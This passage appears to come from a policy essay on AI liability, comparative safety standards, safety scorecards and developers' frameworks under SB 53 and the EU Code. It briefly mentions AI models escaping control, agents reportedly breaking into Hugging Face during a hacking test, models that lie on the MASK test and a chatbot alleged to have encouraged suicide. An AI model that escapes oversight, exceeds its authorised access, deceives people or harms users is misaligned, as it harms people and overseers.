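All of these studies concern products that injured people often enough for companies, lawyers and insurers to learn from experience. Liability works less well for a catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or undesirable.

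Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and a careless release carries a 3 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. A $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. This would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion, and the developer wouldn't buy it.

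Negligence can do better here. If the court considers the precaution reasonable, a developer that takes it pays $1 billion and owes nothing after a catastrophe. A developer that doesn't take it expects to lose $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of $50 billion, so it would choose to take the precaution. Liability falls sharply once a developer meets the legal standard, which gives it little reason to exceed the standard but helps to get a company with limited assets to meet it. The effect disappears if the developer doubts that the court will recognise reasonable care, or has much less to lose.

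Victims must also prove that the developer caused their harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. A developer can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen a criminal's misuse of its model. States already disagree about whether gun manufacturers should pay for mass shootings, and they could disagree similarly about AI.

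Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that lawsuits produce valuable information about how to avoid accidents. A settlement may produce very little of this information if the parties keep the evidence and terms private. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, though they would prefer both.

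### Punitive damages and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been much worse. The award would reflect the catastrophe the developer risked, because the developer could never pay for that catastrophe if it happened. Weil would allow such awards even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

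Suppose a model escapes a company's control and causes $10 million in damage. Suppose also that experts estimate that for every dollar of ordinary harm, such escapes create an expected three dollars of harm too large for any company to pay for. A court could then add $30 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation, to account for the larger harms. A developer that expected this would have more reason to prevent even small escapes.

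The main difficulty is the estimate of three dollars, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. One jury might hear that the ratio was three and another that it was 3,000. Past awards suggest that the results could be poor. Viscusi surveyed the 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million that American courts had made by 2008, including one of $145 billion against the tobacco industry, and found that they bore little relation to any principle of deterrence. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's approach also works only if a minor accident comes first, and some catastrophes may give no such warning.

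Weil also supports compulsory liability insurance, which could cover damages larger than a developer's assets. Insurance might reward stronger methods directly. If an insurer charged Alder $20 million less a year for using a better filter, Alder would benefit without waiting for a lawsuit. But the insurer would have to know how much the filter reduced expected claims.

Insurers have sometimes responded to uncertain liability by withdrawing cover. Viscusi describes how large and variable losses in the 1980s led American insurers to raise their prices and in some cases refuse cover. Parts of the industry have responded similarly to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company instead links insurance for AI agents to an audit against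 its own safety standard. This gives businesses a reason to meet the standard, but it is far from pricing the methods that frontier developers use to prevent a catastrophe.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to "take reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft would have required "reasonable assurance", which critics considered too demanding. The bill would also have required a written safety plan and let the state's Attorney General sue.

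In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the bill to rely mostly on deterrence. The state would hold a developer responsible if it caused a catastrophe, rather than prescribe or police safety measures in advance. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that best practice was still developing and that detailed requirements might lock the wrong methods into law.

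This approach is better suited to encouraging stronger methods than SB 53's later rule that a developer must follow whatever framework it writes. A vague plan would satisfy SB 53 but could seriously hurt the developer's case in court after a disaster. However, Anthropic's version relied on lawsuits to address the type of harm that van der Merwe and colleagues consider least suited to lawsuits. A developer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it, or to occur after its current managers had left, would have had less reason to improve its plan.

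Legislators accepted some of the changes in August and narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it in September, objecting that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a developer used them in risky settings.

### Lawsuits and liability bills

Courts have had few chances to say what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. Software companies have long been hard to sue, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, partly because lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for writing software. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on general-purpose AI in 2024, and the most common answer to whether software alone counts as a product was no.

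Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to test that answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't produce a verdict on what the company should have done.

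The parents of a 16-year-old raised the question of method more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to release the model sooner. If a court accepted that argument, the length and quality of testing would become part of reasonable care. These cases involve one identifiable user and a saved conversation, so causation is much easier to investigate than in a cyberattack by an unknown criminal.

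Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems under federal product liability law, whereas the RISE Act would limit developers' liability.

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that a defect in the product caused their harm, but not that the developer was careless. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless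 a member state has removed this defence. The test is based on general knowledge rather than the developer's own, so a company can't plead ignorance of a flaw that it would have found by using a published elicitation technique.

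## Does comparing developers raise the standard?

Under Europe's new product liability law, a court may have to measure a developer against what the rest of its field knew. A regulator can make a similar comparison before any harm occurs by judging each developer against its rivals. The regulator then needs to know only how safe other companies have made their models, not how safe a model could be. Whether this raises the standard depends on which rivals the regulator chooses and what a developer gains by making safer models than theirs.

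### Three developers, three levels

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third invented developer, Cedar, have safety levels of 110, 90 and 100 on a scale that everyone accepts. Each does only what the regulator requires.

The regulator first tells each developer to match the average of its two rivals. Birch has to rise from 90 to 105, Cedar can stay at 100, and Alder can drop from 110 to 95. At the next review, Birch can fall to 97.5 and Alder has to rise to 102.5. Their distance from 100 halves at each review, so all three settle at 100. Birch ends up 10 points safer than it started, and Alder 10 points less safe.

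If each developer has to match its best rival instead, Birch and Cedar must reach 110. Alder can drop at first to 100, the level of its best rival, Cedar, but it has to return to 110 once the others get there. All three settle at 110, and none has a reason to go further.

This result depends on the regulator reviewing all three at the same time. If Alder's review comes first, Alder drops to 100 before the others have moved, and all three stay at 100. The regulator could prevent this by requiring everyone to match the highest level any developer has ever reached. But Alder's own record would then count against it, which brings back the ratchet effect.

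### Letting the leader keep the gain

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (1985) notes that a regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs. He proposes basing the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, which rewards the firm that cuts its costs the most. Each firm then chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society.

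Shleifer compares this with Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case. Suppose three hospitals each spend $10,000 on a hip operation, and Medicare pays each one the average cost of the other two. If one hospital cuts its cost to $9,000, it still receives $10,000 and keeps the difference. The other two now receive $9,500, so they lose $500 on each operation until they cut their own costs. The first hospital can safely reveal its saving because its costs never affect its own payment.

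A regulator could apply the same idea to safety with this formula:

payment = $1 million × (developer's level − average level of its rivals)

Alder is 15 points above its rivals' average, so it receives $15 million. Birch is 15 points below, so it pays $15 million, and Cedar neither pays nor receives anything. The payments always add up to zero, so the scheme costs taxpayers only its administration. If Alder spends $0.8 million to raise its score to 111, it receives another $1 million. Each developer keeps improving until the next point would cost more than $1 million.

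No current AI law pays developers in this way. A duty to match rivals compares developers, as Shleifer's scheme does, but does not reward those that do better. A developer that invents a stronger method therefore has to benefit in some other way, perhaps by attracting customers who value safety or because a rising standard raises its rivals' costs.

### What a fair comparison needs

The formula works only if the regulator can measure every developer's safety on the same scale, and developers don't yet report on one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their frameworks differ in risk tiers, thresholds and how often they require evaluations. If Alder's model completes 20 per cent of the weapon-related tasks Alder set and Birch's completes 40 per cent of the tasks Birch set, the gap may exist only because Birch chose easier tasks or elicited more of its model's ability.

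The models also have to be comparable. A developer with a weak model can keep risk low with a simple filter, while one with the most capable model may need much more protection to keep risk equally low. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences the regulator can observe. Medicare can estimate how much more a sicker patient costs by comparing thousands of hospitals, but an AI regulator with five companies can't reliably separate the effect of a better safeguard from the effects of a different model, product and set of customers.

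Finally, comparing developers raises the standard only if they don't agree to keep safety low. Suppose each further point of safety costs $0.8 million. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all rise by 10 points, each spends $8 million and its payment doesn't change, so all three would save money by agreeing not to improve. Any one of them could gain $2 million by breaking the agreement and rising 10 points, but with only three companies the others would soon notice.

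German carmakers made an agreement of this kind. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for over five years on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. They could clean it better than the law required but agreed not to compete on this, partly by settling the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement. A regulator that compared the three companies' cars would have found them similar and might have concluded that the companies couldn't do better.

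### The Frontier Model Forum

An industry body can reach nearly all the leading AI developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together, and Amazon and Meta joined later. If Birch finds an attack that gets past its filter, it can warn the others through a body like this before criminals try the attack on them.

Some members have promised to use the Forum in this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic promised in its framework to tell organisations such as the Forum about worrying weapons-related capabilities, and that Amazon described in its own exchanging threat patterns through the Forum. These promises suggest that warnings can spread between members, but they aren't evidence that any member has adopted a stronger method as a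 result.

Safety frameworks spread quickly. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a developer piloted the first one in September 2023, and twelve developers now have one. The 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, is a likelier cause than the Forum, because about half of the twelve developers are outside the Forum.

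There is also some evidence that companies settle for a comfortable norm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the five Forum members among them all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Companies that had to match an average would behave the same way.

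However, the Forum may have had little effect on its members' scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies outside the Forum, scored in the same middle group. Large companies with similar products, lawyers and business secrets may make similar decisions without discussing them. Wan and colleagues measured disclosure, so their result doesn't show whether the members' safeguards are also average.

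### Finding the state of the art

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise state-of-the-art evaluations, so someone has to determine which techniques qualify. No one can determine that from published results from different companies' models.

A direct trial could show which developer's technique is strongest. An evaluator would give three teams the same model, tasks and amount of time. If Alder's technique got the model to complete 20 per cent of the tasks, Birch's 35 per cent and Cedar's 60 per cent, Cedar's would be the strongest for that model. The teams would have to repeat the trial on other models because the ranking might change. The developers would also have to let an outsider use techniques they might prefer to keep secret.

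The Commission's AI Office could make a rougher comparison from the reports signatories send it. If Cedar consistently gets much stronger performance from its models than Alder gets from similar ones, officials can ask Alder why, without revealing what Cedar does. They would need to judge whether the models were similar, which Alder would dispute.

Officials would also have to look beyond the documents companies write to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. Its separate Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what is legally required. This separation lets OpenAI try a new method without legally committing to it. But a regulator that compared only the legal documents might set the standard below what the best developers already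 do.

Under the Code, a developer that relies on a "safe reference model" compares its new model with an earlier one instead of with rivals. The reference model's level is fixed, so if it is at level 100, a new model at 100 qualifies for the Code's lighter requirements even if another developer has since reached 120.

If the original tests missed a way to misuse the reference model, a new model with the same flaw will look just as safe in the comparison.

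### Best available techniques

European pollution law has a much more developed way of turning a comparison into a standard. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large factories and power plants to perform as well as they could with the "best available techniques". A technique is "best" if it is the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" if companies can use it at an industrial scale and a viable cost, so techniques that have only shown promise in a laboratory don't count.

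An office in Seville collects data from plants across Europe. Governments, companies and environmental groups then use the data to agree on a range of emissions that plants can achieve with the best available techniques. Local regulators must normally set each plant's limits within that range, although they can allow higher emissions where the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. A plant can use any technique that meets its limits.

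The procedure resembles a duty to match one's better rivals and has the same weakness, since a plant that already meets its limit gains nothing under the directive by emitting less. Many regulators also set limits at the lenient end of the range. A 2024 revision therefore requires them to set the strictest limits each plant can achieve.

The benchmarks change slowly. The Commission aims to revise each one within eight years, and plants then have four years to comply. It adopted benchmarks for large power plants in 2006 and replaced them in 2017, and existing plants had until 2021 to meet the new ones. The one advantage of this delay is that a company with a cleaner method can profit from that method for years before the benchmarks rise to match it.

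AI regulators couldn't wait eight years. At the end of 2018, OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. A benchmark designed for models of that time would be useless at the end of 2026 for testing systems that can break into computer networks. The AI Office would probably have to revise its view of the best elicitation methods at least once a year. It would also have far fewer companies to learn from than the office in Seville, and much less agreement about what to measure.

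The directive also lets regulators relax a plant's limits while it tests an emerging technique, for up to nine months under the original law and 30 months under the revision. An AI regulator could similarly relax requirements while a developer tests new safeguards against ordinary misuse, such as fraud. This would be harder to justify for safeguards against weapons, where one failure during the trial could be irreversible.

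### When a rival lowers its safeguards

Comparing developers can also lower the standard. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected immediately.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, attaches four conditions to any adjustment. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

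Suppose Alder, at 110, has a clause like this, and Birch releases a dangerous model at 90. The last condition would let Alder drop as far as 91. If Birch later fell to 80, Alder could drop to 81. Alder would always be safer than Birch, but Birch would set the standard for both. The condition on overall risk might stop Alder much earlier, though Alder itself would decide whether that condition applied.

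Similar provisions have appeared in other companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the previous version, allowed the company to consider how much risk a release would add relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

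The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards lose a developer customers but do little to protect the public when an attacker can use a less careful company's model. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's warning that fixed thresholds could put developers at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The argument is sound for one developer but weaker for several. Suppose Birch's model helps 50 people carry out an attack. Alder then relaxes its own model's safeguards and helps five more people, who wouldn't have used Birch's model. Alder can fairly describe this as a small increase. But if four developers reason the same way and each helps five different people, the total rises from 50 to 70, a 40 per cent increase, even though each developer added only 10 per cent to the original harm.

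A clause like this could also protect a company under California's SB 53, because a developer that relaxed its safeguards as its framework allowed wouldn't be violating the framework. Under a duty to keep risk acceptable, a rival's carelessness might help explain why the developer relaxed its safeguards, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the developer had met the duty.

The clauses would be less dangerous if someone other than the developer decided when they applied. And if a regulator could restrict Birch's model directly, Alder would not need to lower its own safeguards.

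### Public scores for AI developers

Outside groups already compare AI developers. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average across six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

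The table compares the results with the previous summer's, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with the grades from the winter edition in between.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
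| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Six of the seven companies graded in both summer editions raised their grades over the year, mostly by small amounts, while xAI's fell sharply. But between the winter and summer editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four companies' grades fell. Anthropic has led throughout. It scored 2.13 in the first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and nearly all its improvement since then came before the summer of 2025. The slowdown would be expected if a leader gained little by extending its lead, but it could have other explanations.

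Small changes in these scores may mean little. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and the experts can weigh indicators as they like. The experts rely mainly on public information, so they can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its aims, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now.

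SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in risk management, assesses only safety frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Anthropic had also led SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, with 35 per cent. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

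Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it copied the best promise any of the 12 had made on each criterion. A duty to match the best rival on each criterion could raise scores to that level, at least on paper, but no higher. In risk governance, which covers matters such as who can halt a release, copying the best would raise the median company's score from 20 to 75 per cent. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the median would rise only from 17 to 28 per cent, because no company had a good method to copy.

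The scores are based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Of the 65 highest marks, 24 went to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that those companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Readers may also struggle to tell how a framework has changed since its last score. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Under a strict test, the companies' own accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages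 are uncertain.

### Did the scores change anything?

The best evidence that developers respond to comparison comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities produce. It scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each type of information they disclose, such as how much computing power they used. The average score was 37 in 2023. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the index, and the companies they assessed disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose to 58.

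The average score then fell to 40 in 2025, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that new criteria may explain part of the fall. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had disclosed before. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. A company can answer a questionnaire one year and lose interest the next, particularly if it faces no consequences.

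This is evidence that an index changed what companies disclosed, but not that it made their models safer. The Future of Life Institute's results are even weaker evidence. In its 2026 report, the institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework and more evaluations, and notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Meta may have acted because of those laws, its new models or its low grades. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey for this report, though it had answered every previous one.

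The same institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if risks became too high. These four companies have the best scores in the index, but this evidently didn't lead them to keep the promises, some of which they had made conditional on what competitors did.

### Ratings of restaurants, factories and surgeons

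A well-known example of public ratings is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

The last finding didn't hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, which made the later decline look like an effect of the policy. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same decline. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they prevented illness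 is weak.

A study of environmental ratings gives better support. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel followed several hundred companies after a rating agency for ethical investors greatly expanded its coverage. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

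If AI developers respond in the same way, a low score should lead them to start with the problems that cost least to fix. Publishing a whistleblowing policy, for example, costs much less than improving elicitation. The study also suggests that ratings work best alongside regulation, so the new laws could make companies take their scores more seriously.

Heart surgery shows how a rating can backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for each hospital's and surgeon's bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons often knew more about a patient's condition than the adjustment captured, so they could improve their scores by turning away the riskiest cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that operations shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and patients with serious heart disease did worse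 overall, especially the sickest.

An AI developer could similarly improve its score by leaving out the tests its model is most likely to fail. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that xAI had published no results on whether its model could carry out AI research, but they had no evidence that xAI was trying to protect its grade. Raters could reduce this incentive by choosing the tests themselves and marking a missing result as a failure. They would then need access to the models, which most developers give only to evaluators they choose.

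## What have AI developers done under these duties?

By December 2026, California had been able to enforce SB 53 for less than a year, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier developers for about four months. That is enough time for companies to publish new documents, but it is probably too early to tell whether either law has made them test or protect their models better.

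Developers had other reasons to change their safety practices in 2026. In June, the Trump administration restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A safeguard introduced in September could be a response to either event or to the law.

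The state laws also copied much of what companies already did. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills, finds that modest measures mirroring industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. All twelve safety frameworks that METR counted were in place before SB 53 took effect. A framework published in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything, and what companies added or removed is more informative.

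### Two documents at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it would meet SB 53's requirement with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

The compliance framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes the company's approach to safeguards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says its tiers carry no binding safeguards. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, so this is a critic's reading.

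In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy too. Earlier versions matched capability levels with required safeguards and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 drops that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, describes other commitments that were weakened or removed. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, but the policy now makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. It also drops the threshold for AI that could replace an entry-level researcher, along with the promise to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level.

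Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The company also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. That promise comes closer to requiring stronger methods than anything in SB 53, although Anthropic judges the evidence itself. Williams and Freund stress that the company didn't lower any of its existing safeguards.

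The compliance framework is broader than version 3.0 in one respect. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 no longer covers nuclear and radiological risks or refers to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all three, and Anthropic would have had trouble leaving them out because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. The law seems to have kept Anthropic covering these risks without making it promise much about them.

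Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It didn't cite the law as a reason. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

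Anthropic had also loosened the policy before any American law applied. In May 2025, the month it first used its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. That month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises about the next safety level.

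Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in a passage Gallagher quotes that the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account supports the earlier point that thresholds that trigger demanding requirements discourage thorough elicitation, and a legal duty with the same structure would create the same pressure.

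Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy removed the threshold, and with it a promise that might soon have become binding. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which served some of the same purpose.

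In its December post, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It later dropped the pause commitment openly, with a long explanation, but SB 53 did not apply to that commitment because it was in a voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even if Anthropic had used the policy as its legal framework, it could have made the same change by publishing a justification within 30 days.

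### OpenAI's legal baseline

Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements".

Parts of the legal document are demanding. OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations and treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better techniques may reveal more. It also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A developer that followed these rules would have trouble using a quick, weak test to show that a model was safe.

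Other parts of the framework leave OpenAI a lot of freedom. It "may" consult outside experts, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment". Its legal department oversees updates and decides which ones are needed to keep the framework state of the art. Lawyers are well placed to notice a change in the rules, but they are less likely than safety researchers to know when a new elicitation technique has made the old one obsolete.

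The framework also describes when OpenAI will update its report on a model. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. The EU's Code also lists a material improvement in evaluation methods, which OpenAI doesn't mention. OpenAI's list isn't exhaustive, and the document is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI must give the AI Office. But someone relying on the summary wouldn't learn that better evaluation methods can be a reason to test a model again.

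OpenAI's legal framework is also broader than its voluntary one in some respects. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's legal framework includes it. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no specific risk tiers and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The EU's rules have led OpenAI to cover the subject again but haven't yet produced a method for measuring it before release.

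A developer could write a document with much less effort by filling in the blanks in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that marks the clauses that come from the Code or SB 53. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. In METR's view, a company that signed the Code and only completed the template would fall short of its promise.

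### Google, Meta and xAI

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the frameworks then in use at these three companies dated from between July and September 2025. All three appeared after the EU published its Code and before SB 53 took effect.

Google's version 3.0, from September, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and extended its coverage of misalignment and of models used inside the company. These changes bring it closer to the Code, which Google signed, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Code caused them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Google for retreating from its promise to pause. They also couldn't tell who inside the company could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives.

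Meta's framework became more detailed about how its models might cause harm and gained provisions on loss of control. But the reviewers criticised it for narrowing the risks it covers, leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving the board no power over releases. Meta is unlikely to have made the improvements because it supports regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047, opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups and asked for a federal law to override state ones.

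xAI took a different approach and set a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 per cent.

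A score that close to the limit could mean that xAI worked on honesty only until the model passed, as the power plants did when their scrubbers removed exactly 90 per cent of sulphur dioxide. It could also be chance, since one model isn't enough to show a pattern. The earlier release is more informative because the clear numerical limit made the breach easy to spot but didn't prevent it. At the time, no American law required xAI to follow its framework.

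### Who signed the EU's Code

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code by August 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the Code's copyright rules.

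xAI therefore accepted the part that requires state-of-the-art testing and rejected the parts that don't concern catastrophic risk. But signing didn't guarantee strong tests. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found xAI's elicitation weak and gave its risk assessment a D−. Mistral had published no safety framework at all. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary.

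Most leading developers signed the Code even though its highest standard applies to tests whose results may count against them. They may have believed they already met that standard, or expected the AI Office to interpret "state of the art" generously. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year, so signing carried little risk at first.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's own rules?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI described this as its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but treated it as "High" as a precaution.

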